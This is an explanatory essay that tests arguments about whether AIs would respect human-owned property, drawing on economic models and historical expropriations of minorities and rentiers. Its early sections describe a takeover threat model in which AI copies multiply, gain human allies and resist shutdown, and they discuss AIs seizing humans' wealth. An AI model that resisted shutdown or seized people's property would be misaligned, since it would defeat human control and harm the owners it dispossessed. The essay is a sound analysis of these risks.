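# When majorities take the wealth of rich minorities and rentiers, and what this suggests for humans who own capital while AIs do the work

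## Why compare human owners with dispossessed minorities?

Expropriation is the taking of property by a state, or with its backing, without the owner's free consent, with or without payment. Governments have done it to trading minorities, landlords, churches and foreign oil companies, while other owners, about as rich and about as few, kept what they had. Historians and economists study these cases, and people also cite them in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect AIs to do nearly all the work one day, while humans, far outnumbered by them, live on what they own and rely on property law to keep it. Since nobody can test that arrangement in advance, the nearest thing to evidence is what happened to past groups who owned a great deal and depended on other people's willingness to let them keep it.

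### The dispute about AI

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, works at the AI company Anthropic. He argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Wiblin and Harris (2023) published a long interview with him on the subject, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

Karnofsky argues that because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trained the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could then use the same machines to run copies of it. He roughly estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and work out how to run more copies on each machine, so their population might quickly reach billions. He thinks unplugging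 them would be harder than it sounds, because some would find human allies willing to buy property and run servers for them.

All of this concerns what AIs could do. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that they want to overthrow humanity, and defers explaining why they would.

The other side of the dispute is mostly about those reasons, and its classic statement is *Prefer Law to Values*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2009). If you had to move to another country and still worked, you would want one where people valued your skills. If you were retiring, you would care less about that and more about cheap goods, company you liked and a low risk of robbery. Either way, you would not spend long studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks humans should judge future robots in the same way. While robots are only about as able as people, the two can trade and settle their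 quarrels under a law acceptable to both. Once robots are vastly more able, humans have little left to sell and are in the position of the retirees. They then need little from the robots beyond respect for property rights, because in so rich an economy their "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable if not central place.

Hanson's argument depends on robots settling their disputes with humans under the same law that governs their disputes with one another. A companion post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that modest savings now could keep many descendants alive later, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence. This also depends on property rights holding.

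Karnofsky and Hanson could both be right, because a group can have the power to rob its neighbours and still have good reasons not to. The historical cases are relevant because the majorities in them, or the states acting for them, usually had that power, but it was uncertain whether they would use it.

Writers on Hanson's side disagree about how much humans would still have to offer. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would lose heavily in the fight. They would give AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides have something to gain from peace. But they assume that AIs would still want to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres. Assadi drops that assumption in *The case for AI property rights* and argues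 that AIs would spare even idle owners, because robbing them would make every AI's own property less safe.

The economist Bryan Caplan is even more confident about what ownership brings. In a review for Econlib (2016) of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of "ems", or human brains emulated on computers, he wrote that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, they would be fabulously wealthy and "ultimately in charge", despite being outnumbered. Beren (2024) doubts this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, pointing to the landed aristocracies that declined during the Industrial Revolution.

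### Why minorities and not pensioners

Hanson's comparison of human owners with retirees is probably too optimistic. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he observed that working adults could try to kill all the retirees and seize their property. He thinks altruism restrains them less than laws and norms, which work chiefly through threats of punishment and disapproval, and the fear that anyone who starts one such grab could become the target of the next.

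But pensioners have protections besides the law. They are the workers' own parents, they vote, and most workers expect to join them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, argues that a society that leaves its old people alone is poor evidence for the strength of law, because sympathy or a mere wish to look decent would produce the same result. Assadi made a similar concession in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview for the podcast AXRP, declining to rest much on human retirees because people have special norms about the old.

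A harder test of the retiree argument is how majorities treat people they would not mind robbing. The LessWrong reply suggests looking at criminals, certain foreigners at certain times, and hated ethnic and religious minorities. If such people kept their property for long periods, something other than affection protected them, and it might also restrain an AI that cares nothing for humans. If they lost it whenever taking it was easy, the argument is much weaker.

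### What the comparison claims

The comparison has three conditions. First, the owners are few and the workers many. Second, the workers produce nearly everything, so what the owners consume comes out of the workers' output. Third, enforcement of property rights comes to depend on the workers, because they staff the police, courts, army and land registry, or at least nobody can run these without them. In the AI case, humans are the owners and AIs are the workers.

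The last condition matters most. A small propertied class with a loyal army is one of the most common arrangements in history, and it can last for centuries. But when the soldiers and clerks belong to the other side, the value of a title deed depends entirely on whether they choose to enforce it.

Humans today meet none of these conditions, since they are numerous, they work, and their police officers and judges are human. Even the several hundred million AI copies in Karnofsky's example would equal only about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, though headcount may be the wrong measure because the side with most of the power wins such conflicts. The comparison therefore applies to a possible future like the one described in the AXRP interview. Around 2100, after AIs and humans have worked side by side for some decades, AIs do basically all the work and humans live off the proceeds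 of land and companies.

Even then, the comparison does not cover all humans. In his *Quillette* essay, Hanson divides the world into AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. He puts almost everyone alive today in the last group. If AIs suddenly took most jobs, these people would lose their wages and risk destitution, but they would have little property for anyone to seize. Hanson proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of the kinds of assets the owners hold if the jobs disappeared. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains why ownership would matter much more than it does now: concentrated ownership of something drives income inequality only if that thing earns a large share of all income.

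The comparison also assumes that there are many AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises the possibility that one AI gets far enough ahead to control the world, or that several merge or build a common successor. Historical cases are of little use here. There would be no majority whose members had to trust one another, and so no shared law that could protect human owners.

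### Terms, and three kinds of owner

A state that forces a farmer to sell a field for a new railway has expropriated him, even if it pays the full price. Nationalization is expropriation in which the state becomes the owner of a firm or industry. The Bolsheviks nationalized Russian industry between 1918 and 1921 without compensation.

A rentier is a person or body that lives on income from property without working it, such as a landlord in the capital whose tenants farm his estate. A market-dominant minority, a term from the legal scholar Amy Chua, is an ethnic minority that controls a share of the economy far above its share of the population. The ethnic Chinese in much of Southeast Asia are the standard example. Human capital is skill, knowledge and business contacts, which nobody can seize without also seizing the person who has them. For example, a government can confiscate a surgeon's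 clinic but not her training.

Owners differ in ways that ought to affect their safety. Some, like shopkeepers and farmers, work their own property, so a government that removes them also loses their work. Others, like bondholders and absentee landlords, only draw an income, and if they disappear, the same people can keep working in the same fields and factories. Still others, like the shareholders of a foreign mining company, live abroad. They usually have no vote and few friends in the country where their property lies, though they may have a powerful government at home.

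Many of the best-known cases involve shopkeepers and foreign companies, but the humans in Hanson's scenario are rentiers. In the passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, they live on investment returns, far from the em cities, so they may resemble foreigners too. Because they don't work, lessons from working minorities don't automatically apply to them. If shopkeepers were spared because they were useful, humans who are no longer useful would lack that protection.

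### What might have protected them

Six things might explain why some owners kept their property.

- Usefulness: the owners do something that the majority needs and can't easily do for itself, so driving them out costs more than it brings in.
- Mobility, or more exactly asset mobility: how cheaply an owner can move wealth out of the taker's reach. Gold and bank balances travel well. Orchards don't.
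- Law: courts and constitutions stand in the way, and members of the majority hesitate to weaken rules that also guard their own belongings.
- Bargaining power: the owners can make the taking expensive, by withholding investment, by voting as a bloc or by fighting. Assadi notes in the AXRP interview that weak groups often do a lot of damage in wars they lose, as insurgencies show.
- Outside protectors: a foreign government or an imperial power will punish the taker.
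- A shared stake: part of the majority owns a piece of the same property, or has partners and relatives among the owners, and would lose along with them.

These protections overlap, so it is hard to tell which one made the difference. A surgeon is useful and can also emigrate, so if a government treats surgeons well, either fact could be the reason. Land can't be moved, and people who own it without farming it are often the least useful, so landlords tend to lack both protections. The most informative cases are those in which one protection was present and another absent. In Hanson's retiree argument, humans no longer have usefulness to protect them, so the argument relies mainly on law and to some degree on a shared stake. *The Age of Em* suggests that ems may hesitate to expropriate humans if both rely on the same legal and financial systems and keep direct social ties.

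### A selected sample

Famous expropriations are a bad sample of what happens to rich minorities, because cases become famous when people lose everything. Few people write about a merchant community that paid its taxes, lived safely and kept its wealth for two hundred years.

Studying only the groups that lost their property can be badly misleading, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 200 rich minorities lived under majorities able to rob them, and that 10 of them, or 5%, lost their property. A historian who studied only those 10 would find that every one was rich, small in number and resented, and might conclude that such groups are doomed. Suppose also that 8 of those 10 were useful traders, as were 180 of the 190 groups that kept their property. Then 8 of the 188 useful groups lost their property, about 4%, compared with 2 of the 12 others, about 17%. The historian would see only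 that most of the groups that lost their property were useful, and might conclude that usefulness gave no protection.

The LessWrong reply to Hanson points out that majorities could combine to rob minorities now, but mostly don't. Its author guesses that even hated minorities usually fare much better than they would without law, but admits to not having looked into this extensively. The guess is reasonable, but a list of expropriations can miss some of the harm. The same post notes that it isn't hard to steal from a minority under the guise of justice. Refused licences and lawsuits lost before a hostile judge can slowly strip a group of its wealth without appearing on such a list. The list can also miss groups that saw trouble coming and left early, or never built up anything worth taking.

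The rate of expropriation matters because small risks add up. Caplan made this argument against Hanson in a second piece for Econlib (2016). Ems think so fast that one human year contains millennia of their history. Caplan estimated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%, which is the result for a hundred generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. If the chance per generation were 0.005%, the annual chance would be about 0.5%, and a list of famous expropriations can't show which of the two rates is right.

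## When does it pay a majority to take a minority's wealth?

A majority can take a rich minority's wealth gradually, through taxes, or all at once. Either way, the majority also suffers some harm, because people who expect to lose what they earn or own will work less, invest less, move their money or fight. Economists and political scientists have modeled how great that harm must be before the majority does better by holding back. These models don't measure how often majorities have taken wealth from minorities, but they help identify which facts about owners and their property should matter.

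### How high a tax voters choose

Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) asks what stops a poor majority with the vote from equalizing incomes. A few very high incomes usually pull the mean above the median, which is the income of the person in the middle. If the government taxes everyone at the same rate and divides the revenue equally, the person in the middle and everyone poorer get back more than they pay, and together they are a majority.

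Meltzer and Richard argue that a majority limits how much it takes because taxes reduce the income there is to tax. People who keep less of their wages work less, and some stop working, so each increase in the rate brings in less than the one before. The median voter, whose vote decides the rate, stops supporting increases when another would cost her as much as it brought her. Even a voter who did no work and lived entirely on payments funded by the tax would want a rate below 100%, since a 100% rate would leave nothing to hand out.

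Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), use a simpler version, in which a tax rate τ destroys a share C(τ) of national income. A person with income y then ends up with

(1 − τ)y + (τ − C(τ))ȳ

where ȳ is the mean income. The first term is what she keeps of her own income and the second is the payment everyone receives. Her favourite tax rate is the one at which C′(τ) = 1 − y/ȳ. If the loss grows with the square of the rate, so that C(τ) = τ²/2, then C′(τ) is just τ, and the median voter chooses

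τ = 1 − (median income ÷ mean income).

Suppose the mean income is 100 and the median is 70. The median voter chooses a tax of 30%, which takes an average of 30 per person. Of that, 4.5 is lost and everyone gets 25.5 back. She pays 21, so she gains 4.5. At 20% or 40% she would gain only 4, and at 60% she would gain nothing. Someone with an income of 500 pays 150 and gets the same 25.5 back. We assume for convenience that the loss grows with the square of the tax rate. If taxes do more damage than that, voters will choose a lower rate.

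In Meltzer and Richard's model, the rich are protected from heavy taxes because they would respond by working less. This gives little protection to rentiers, who don't work. The model has no capital and no property taxes, and Meltzer and Richard remark that a pensioner with a large property income would rationally vote to tax wages but not property.

The rich also lose some allies if politics divides people by ethnicity. In the basic model, anyone with an above-average income votes against all redistribution. But Acemoglu and Robinson also consider an ethnic majority that taxes everyone and pays the proceeds only to its own members. With the same squared loss, a member of the majority wants a tax of 1 − s(y/ȳ), where s is the majority's share of the population. If the majority is 80% of the population, a member who earns 10% more than the national average favours a tax of 12%, although he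 would want no tax if everyone received the payments. A member who earns half the average favours 60%. The poorer members' choice wins if they are more than half of the whole population, and otherwise the richer members' choice does.

### When taking everything pays

In the discussion so far, the majority has only voted for taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson also ask when the poor would gain more by overthrowing a rich elite and taking everything it has than by accepting the existing order. They call this condition the revolution constraint.

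Let θ be the share of national income that goes to the rich, δ their share of the population, and μ the share of national income that a seizure would destroy. If the rich hold power and pay no redistributive tax, each poor person has (1 − θ)ȳ/(1 − δ). After a seizure the poor divide whatever is left, and each has (1 − μ)ȳ/(1 − δ). The second amount is larger whenever

θ > μ.

Seizure pays the majority if the rich's share of total income is larger than the share the seizure would destroy. The population shares cancel out, so the condition is the same whether the owners are a tenth of the population or a thousandth.

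For example, ten people have a total income of 100. One rich person has 50, and the other nine share the rest equally. The table below adds the tax the nine would choose in their own interest if they had the vote, again with the squared loss.

| | Income destroyed | The rich person has | Each of the others has |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, no seizure | 0 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Tax of 44% | 9.9 | 31.2 | 6.5 |
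| Seizure that destroys 30% | 30 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Seizure that destroys 45% | 45 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Seizure that destroys 60% | 60 | 0 | 4.4 |

If seizure destroys 30% of income, each of the nine ends up 40% richer than before. If it destroys 60%, each ends up 20% poorer. The condition is fairly hard to meet because seizure damages the whole economy, including what the poor already earned. If it damaged only the property of the rich, the poor would gain whenever any of that property survived.

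The table also shows when the rich can prevent a seizure by agreeing to a tax. If a seizure would destroy 45% of income, it would leave each of the nine with 6.1, and the rich person can match that by agreeing to a tax of about 15%. If it would destroy only 30%, no tax is enough, because a seizure would leave each of the nine with 7.8, and even the best tax for them would leave each with 6.5. In this example, the rich can prevent a seizure this way only if it would destroy at least 41% of income.

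The poor also have to believe that the rich will keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, a chapter of the same book, explain why the poor often don't believe this. Crowds that threaten a government today have usually gone home by next year, and then the rich have no reason to keep their promise. The poor need a credible commitment, which is a promise that the promiser will still have reason to keep when the time comes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites have extended the vote to provide one, because it gives control over future taxes to people who want them. When Earl Grey presented his electoral reform to the British Parliament in 1831, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". On this account, the owners gave up some of their income and their control of the state, and kept the rest of their property.

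The revolution constraint is hard to test because nobody can measure μ before a seizure. Acemoglu and Robinson also use μ loosely, to cover both how hard it is for the poor to organize and how much they would destroy. If a rich minority keeps its property, one can always say μ must have been high. The model is more useful for comparing kinds of owners, since some are clearly easier to replace than others.

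### Property that can leave

The political scientist Carles Boix added asset mobility to this kind of model. In *Democracy and redistribution* (2003), he argues that political regimes depend on what kind of wealth a country has as well as on who owns it.

Suppose moving an asset abroad costs 20% of its value. An owner who leaves keeps 80%, so she will stay if the government takes 15% and go if it takes 25%. The same limit applies to a permanent tax on the income from the asset, because losing a fifth of the income forever is as bad as losing a fifth of the value. The nine voters in the example above would like a tax of 44%, but if the rich person can leave at this cost, they will get more from a tax of 20% than from one that drives her away.

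A landowner can't move her land abroad. She can try to sell it, but buyers expect the same tax and offer less, so she bears most of the loss. A factory owner can't move the building, but she can ship some of the machines abroad, stop repairing the rest and invest elsewhere. Before she built the factory, she could have invested her money anywhere. Raymond Vernon, writing about foreign investors, called this change the "obsolescing bargain". Depositors can move their money abroad within a day, unless the government freezes accounts first. Skilled people take their skills with them, though an engineer who flees may lose her clients and her licence.

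In *Democracy and inequality*, an early version of the argument, Boix (2001) expects taxes on land and mines to become almost confiscatory if the poor can vote. Taxes on mobile capital stay low even if none of it leaves, because voters know that it could. This gives landowners a stronger reason than merchants have to keep the poor from voting, by force if necessary. Boix therefore expects dictatorship where most wealth is immobile, but his model doesn't determine whether the landowners will crush the poor or the poor will win and nationalize the land.

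Boix contrasts commercial Athens, which was partly democratic, with Sparta, which was not, and also points to the early parliaments of the trading belt between Flanders and northern Italy. These cases fit the argument, but merchants differed from landlords in many other ways.

His main model leaves out complete expropriation because he assumes that people produce less as taxes rise, which makes it unattractive to voters. In a footnote he allows that it can happen if incomes hardly respond to taxes, if production can be organized so that incomes don't respond, or if the poor ignore the lost output. Land rented out by an absentee owner fits the first exception well, since the tenants may go on farming it whoever collects the rent.

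Expelling merchants may destroy far more income than removing landlords. Suppose landlords receive 20% of national income and removing them destroys 5%. Everyone else's income then rises from 80% to 95% of the original total. If merchants receive the same 20% but expelling them destroys 30%, because nobody else knows their suppliers and customers, everyone else's income falls from 80% to 70%. These figures are invented, and estimating the real losses requires looking at the historical cases.

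### Whether owners should fear the poor or the state

In *Inequality and Democratisation*, Ansell and Samuels argue that the people with most reason to fear losing their wealth to the state are merchants and manufacturers who are growing rich under a government they don't control. An autocrat strong enough to enforce their contracts is also strong enough to take their money, and can't credibly promise not to. So these merchants and manufacturers demand a share of power to protect themselves. Boix, like Acemoglu and Robinson, instead assumes that the rich mainly fear the poor.

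The model has three groups: a landed elite that rules, a bourgeoisie that owns most of industry, and the masses. The elite takes a share of what the other two groups earn and spends none of it on public goods. The bourgeoisie can accept this or rebel, and the richer it is compared with the elite, the better its chance of winning.

Suppose the elite takes 30% of the bourgeoisie's income, and a rebellion would cost the bourgeoisie 4 and have a 50% chance of ending this. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the bourgeoisie would pay no taxes if it won. With an income of 20, it loses 6 to the elite, so rebelling would save it 3 on average, less than the 4 it costs. With an income of 40, it loses 12, and rebelling would save it 6 on average, so it gains by rebelling. Industrial growth raises the bourgeoisie's income, which makes it more likely to rebel and more likely to win. Unequal land ownership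 makes rebellion less likely, since it makes the elite richer and the bourgeoisie less likely to win.

It follows that land inequality should hold democracy back, while income inequality should go with more democracy, because income inequality often means that a new middle class has pulled ahead of the poor. Ansell and Samuels compare China in 1880 with Britain in 1867, when the Second Reform Act extended the vote. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all, was only 0.24 in China and 0.51 in Britain. Nearly everyone in China was poor, with only about 2% of the population in the middle or upper class. Britain, which had a large urban middle class, was the one that democratized. Sweden was also becoming more unequal in the decades before its first democratic election in 1911.

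Ansell and Samuels also tested both predictions on two sets of inequality data, and the results support them. The tests cover when countries become democracies, not when owners lose their property, so they are only indirect evidence about what owners fear. The greedy autocrat is also an assumption of the model, not a result. Still, Michael Albertus found that autocracies have carried out more large land reforms than democracies, which suggests that rulers can be as dangerous to some owners as voters are.

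### Does inequality lead to redistribution?

If the median-voter model is right, governments redistribute more where the median income is further below the mean. Meltzer and Richard tested their own theory in 1983 and found support for it. But *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?*, a study of US states from 1979 to 1991, found little evidence for it. Comparisons between countries have mostly gone against the theory too. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge Perotti's 1996 finding that taxes and transfers don't take up a larger share of national income in more unequal countries.

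They don't think this settles the matter. Sweden is fairly equal today partly because it has redistributed heavily for seventy years, so a simple comparison confuses cause and effect. It is also more homogeneous than Brazil or the United States, which may make its people more willing to share. And if voters divide by ethnicity, the relevant gap should be the one between ethnic groups, which the usual measures of inequality don't capture.

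Another explanation is that capital can move. In *Inequality and the Size of Government*, Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) separate inequality due to productivity from inequality due to capital. They argue that the standard theory holds for productivity, but that inequality in capital income leads to smaller government if capital is hard to tax. The rich may also gain influence beyond their share of the vote through lobbying or bribery. In an earlier paper, Acemoglu and Robinson expected countries with middling inequality to redistribute more than very equal or very unequal ones, because democracy is less secure in very unequal countries.

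These explanations may be right, but each was added to a theory after its simplest prediction had matched the evidence poorly. Great inequality gives the majority a motive to take from the rich, but the evidence suggests that this motive alone is a poor guide to what governments do.

### What the models leave out

The revolution constraint treats the poor as one person, but each of them would rather let others take the risk. In the example where seizure destroys 30%, each of the nine gains 2.2 whether or not he joined in. In a country of millions, one more rebel makes almost no difference to the outcome, but he may go to prison or be shot. If everyone reasons like this, nobody rebels, however much they would all gain. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, criticizes Acemoglu and Robinson for concentrating on inequality and setting this problem aside.

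Their book does discuss how movements overcome the difficulty of acting together. Leaders can persuade people that taking part is good in itself, or reward those who take part and exclude those who don't. The Vietnamese communists favoured collective farms in principle, but gave peasants private plots in return for their help. During the Rwandan genocide, local officials offered the killers cash, food and drink, let them loot, and controlled who would get the victims' land. When property is easy to divide and hand out, leaders can use it to reward the people who help seize it. Voting takes little effort and carries none of the risk of joining an uprising, so the difficulty of acting together probably protects owners less against elected governments than against uprisings.

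A seizure in the majority's name can also leave most of the majority poorer if only a few people get the loot. Suppose again that seizure destroys 60%, so that the nine lose on average, but that three of them have good connections and divide the rich person's property among themselves. Each of the three ends up with 8.9 instead of 5.6, and each of the other six with 2.2. The three have good reason to go ahead if they control the government or can convince the six that they will benefit too.

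Finally, people care about things besides income. Acemoglu and Robinson say their conclusions hold as long as ideological preferences aren't overriding, but hatred of a minority sometimes is. A majority that would give up a fifth of its income to be rid of a minority will go ahead even when seizure destroys 60%. Other majorities leave property alone even when taking it would pay, because they think robbing people is wrong or fear what a government might do next once it has started.

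## Why would a majority that controls the police and courts respect property?

A title deed has value because police and courts enforce it, but whoever controls them can order them to stop. This makes it hard for a majority to commit credibly to respecting property, since a law against seizure restrains a government only as long as the government obeys it. Even if a majority sincerely promises to leave rich owners alone and writes the promise into a constitution, the owners still have to guess what the majority will want in twenty years, when it will still control the police and may no longer need the owners.

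Some economists think a majority will respect property because it gets more by taxing owners every year than by seizing their wealth all at once. Others think the majority's members fear that if they let the government take someone else's property, it could take theirs too.

### The bandit who stays

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, yet most of them seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed, even though the bandits moved on and he stayed. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) argues that a roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves, so people stop producing anything worth stealing. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps other thieves out, gains more by taking only a part, because his victims then have a reason to plant and build, and he can tax what they produce.

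Greed can make a ruler respect property, but only if he expects to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year.

Suppose an estate brings in 10 a year, the owner pays 5 of this in tax, and the estate would sell for 100. The value the ruler places on future taxes depends on his discount factor, the value to him today of receiving 1 next year. It is low if he is impatient or likely to lose power. A ruler with a 10% chance of being overthrown each year, and no other reason to prefer money now, has a discount factor of 0.90. Tax payments of 5 a year forever, starting today, are worth 5 ÷ (1 − discount factor) to him.

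| What the ruler does | Value to him at 0.96 | Value to him at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the estate alone and taxes it | 125 | 50 |
| Seizes it and sells it for 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seizes it and runs it as well as the owner did | 250 | 100 |
| Seizes it and runs it badly, getting 4 a year | 100 | 40 |

If a ruler can only sell the estate after seizing it, the patient ruler leaves it alone and the impatient one takes it. The two choices are equally good at a discount factor of 0.95. But if a ruler can run the estate as well as its owner did, both rulers gain by seizing it, so patience doesn't protect the owner. The ruler already gets half the estate's income in tax, so he gains from seizure whenever he can earn more than half of what the owner earned from it.

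The price of 100 is probably too high, because anyone buying a stolen estate knows that the ruler might steal it again. If that risk cuts the price to 50, even the impatient ruler gains nothing by selling.

A ruler has good reason to promise never to seize property, since people who fear seizure invest less and so pay less tax. But Olson argues that nobody can fully believe an autocrat's promise, because by definition no judge can overrule him, and because even a king who plans for the long term may fall ill without an heir and start to put short-term gain first. Olson suggests that this is why subjects could be sincere in wishing the king a long life, and why they often favoured dynasties, even though a king's son is rarely the most talented person for the job.

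A ruler can make his promises more believable by giving others the power to punish him if he breaks them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies leaders who are tempted not to pay the supporters who brought them to power. In his model, a leader wins more support if he lets his supporters form a court that could topple him. The court protects those supporters but does little for owners outside it.

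### Is a majority more restrained than a king?

Olson thinks a majority would tax less than an autocrat, because it lives on wages and profits as well as on taxes. Suppose the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one third. At that rate, taking one more dollar in taxes reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat gains the dollar but loses a third of those three dollars in tax revenue, so he breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of the national income loses another dollar in earnings. It loses two dollars to gain one, so it would be better off with a lower rate.

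A group that takes wealth from others bears only its own share of the resulting loss in national income. It therefore gains by taking more until each extra dollar it takes costs the country one dollar divided by that share. A majority that receives four fifths of national income, counting both earnings and transfers, stops when the cost reaches $1.25, while a lobby whose members earn 1% stops only at $100. So damage to the economy will hardly restrain a few well-connected people who expect to get the confiscated businesses.

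The argument is also weaker for seizures than for taxes. A general tax discourages the majority's own work, but a law that takes only the estates of absentee landlords may barely change everyone else's earnings.

Olson thinks property is safest in secure democracies. He admits that elected politicians often have shorter careers than dictators, but the courts in these democracies keep enforcing contracts whoever is in office. People there set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which suggests that they expect the law to last. He also claims that there has never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property.

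But he has in mind a democracy that arises by itself because no leader or group can overpower the rest, and because the groups live too mixed together to divide the country into small dictatorships. The groups agree to share power and set up independent judges because none of them can be sure of winning. An ethnic group with 80% of the votes can expect to win every election in which people vote by ethnicity, so it has less need of judges who might protect it if it lost power.

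### Standing aside while others are robbed

The other possible restraint is the fear of being next, which the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). The paper treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can stay in power as long as at least one of them doesn't resist him. As an illustration, suppose the ruler robs a group of 6 but gains only 3, because some of the wealth is lost in the process. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups take part.

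| | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler robs nobody | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| He robs B and neither group resists | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| He robs B and only B resists | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| He robs B and both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If this happens only once, A does better by standing aside, since helping B would lower A's payoff by 1. B knows this and submits, because resisting alone would leave it worse off. So the ruler robs B, although the two groups together could have stopped him.

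If the game continues, A has to consider what the ruler will do next. Standing aside saves A 1 now, but A will lose 6 if the ruler later robs it. Ignoring the delay, A should help B if standing aside would raise A's own chance of being robbed by more than one in six. The ruler can make helping less attractive by giving A a share of the loot. If he gives A 1 of the 3 he took, helping B costs A 2 in all, and A should help only if standing aside would raise its chance of being robbed by more than one in three. The ruler still ends up with 4, twice what he would have had by robbing nobody.

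The two groups can prevent all this if they agree on a line and each expects the other to resist when the ruler crosses it. The ruler then gets 2 if he leaves both groups alone and 0 if he crosses the line, so he leaves them alone and neither has to resist. Agreeing on the line is the hard part, because people in different positions want different ones. A written constitution can help by naming the acts that everyone should treat as crossing the line, as South Africa's does in its property clause. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises.

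Officials face much the same problem as the two groups. A government needs clerks, police officers and judges to carry out a seizure. One clerk who refuses will probably lose his job, but if most officials refuse, the seizure fails. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-known human rights laws can help officials refuse together. If every administrator knows that the others also know what the law forbids, each can be more confident that he won't be refusing alone. They write about rights violations in general, but the reasoning also applies to property. Such laws help less if the officials all come from the majority and approve of the seizure. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, take the same approach to ordinary citizens, whose willingness to join in punishing wrongdoers can support a legal order.

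In the game, A helps B partly because A may need B's help later. But if B is a small rich minority and A is the other 97% of the population, A can probably topple a ruler alone, so B has no help to offer in return. The minority must then rely on the majority's fear that a government that breaks the rules to harm one group will break them to harm others too. Hanson and Assadi base much of their case on this fear.

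*The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, partly supports this by arguing that the rule of law tends to last longer when the law treats people more equally. That makes sense in Weingast's game, since people who get nothing from a law have little reason to defend it. A law that protects great estates and peasant plots in the same words has many more defenders than one that protects only the estates, provided the peasants think their plots would lose protection if the estates did.

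### England after 1688

Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II rewrote the charters of many English towns to shut out his opponents, the Whigs, and the rival Tories mostly approved. After his brother James II turned similar methods against the Tories, some of their leaders joined leading Whigs in 1688 to invite William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights that followed listed things a king must not do.

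*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the settlement after the 1688 revolution made the government's promises believable. Earlier Stuart kings had forced people to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying bankers he owed more than £1 million. After the revolution Parliament controlled taxation, and after 1701 the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. As lenders responded to these changes, the government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term borrowing fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

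The main criticism is that this evidence concerns lending to the government, and private property shows no similar change. Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, looked at returns on farmland and on rent charges, which are fixed payments secured on land. If buyers had feared seizure before 1688, they would have demanded higher returns, which should have fallen once the danger passed. Clark found no such fall, and concluded that property in England had been secure since at least 1600. The evidence on government debt is also less clear than it looks, because Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and moved largely with wars.

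If Clark is right, Charles II could cheat his bankers without alarming landowners, and the revolution may have made lenders safer while changing little for landowners. England is also weak evidence about how poor majorities would treat property, because few people could vote and wealthy landowners dominated the Parliament that restrained the king.

### Does one seizure frighten every owner?

Suppose the impatient ruler, with a discount factor of 0.90, has 20 estates to tax instead of one. Seizing one brings him 100 but loses him future taxes worth 50, so he gains 50. If the seizure scares the other 19 owners into investing less, so that each pays 4.5 a year instead of 5, he loses 9.5 a year, which is worth 95 to him, and he ends up 45 worse off. If it scares only 5 of them, he loses 25 and ends up 25 better off. Alarm among other owners can therefore restrain even a ruler who doesn't expect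 to last, but only if enough of them think they resemble the victim.

Mexico is the best-known evidence that rulers may leave property alone even when they could soon lose power. Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003), in *The Politics of Property Rights*, studied the country from 1876 to 1929, which includes the long dictatorship of Porfirio Díaz and the revolution that began in 1910. Governments fell repeatedly and generals fought for control, so by Olson's reasoning rulers had a strong incentive to seize what they could. Yet much of the economy did surprisingly well. Manufacturing suffered in the worst years of fighting, but most factory owners kept their factories and production recovered quickly.

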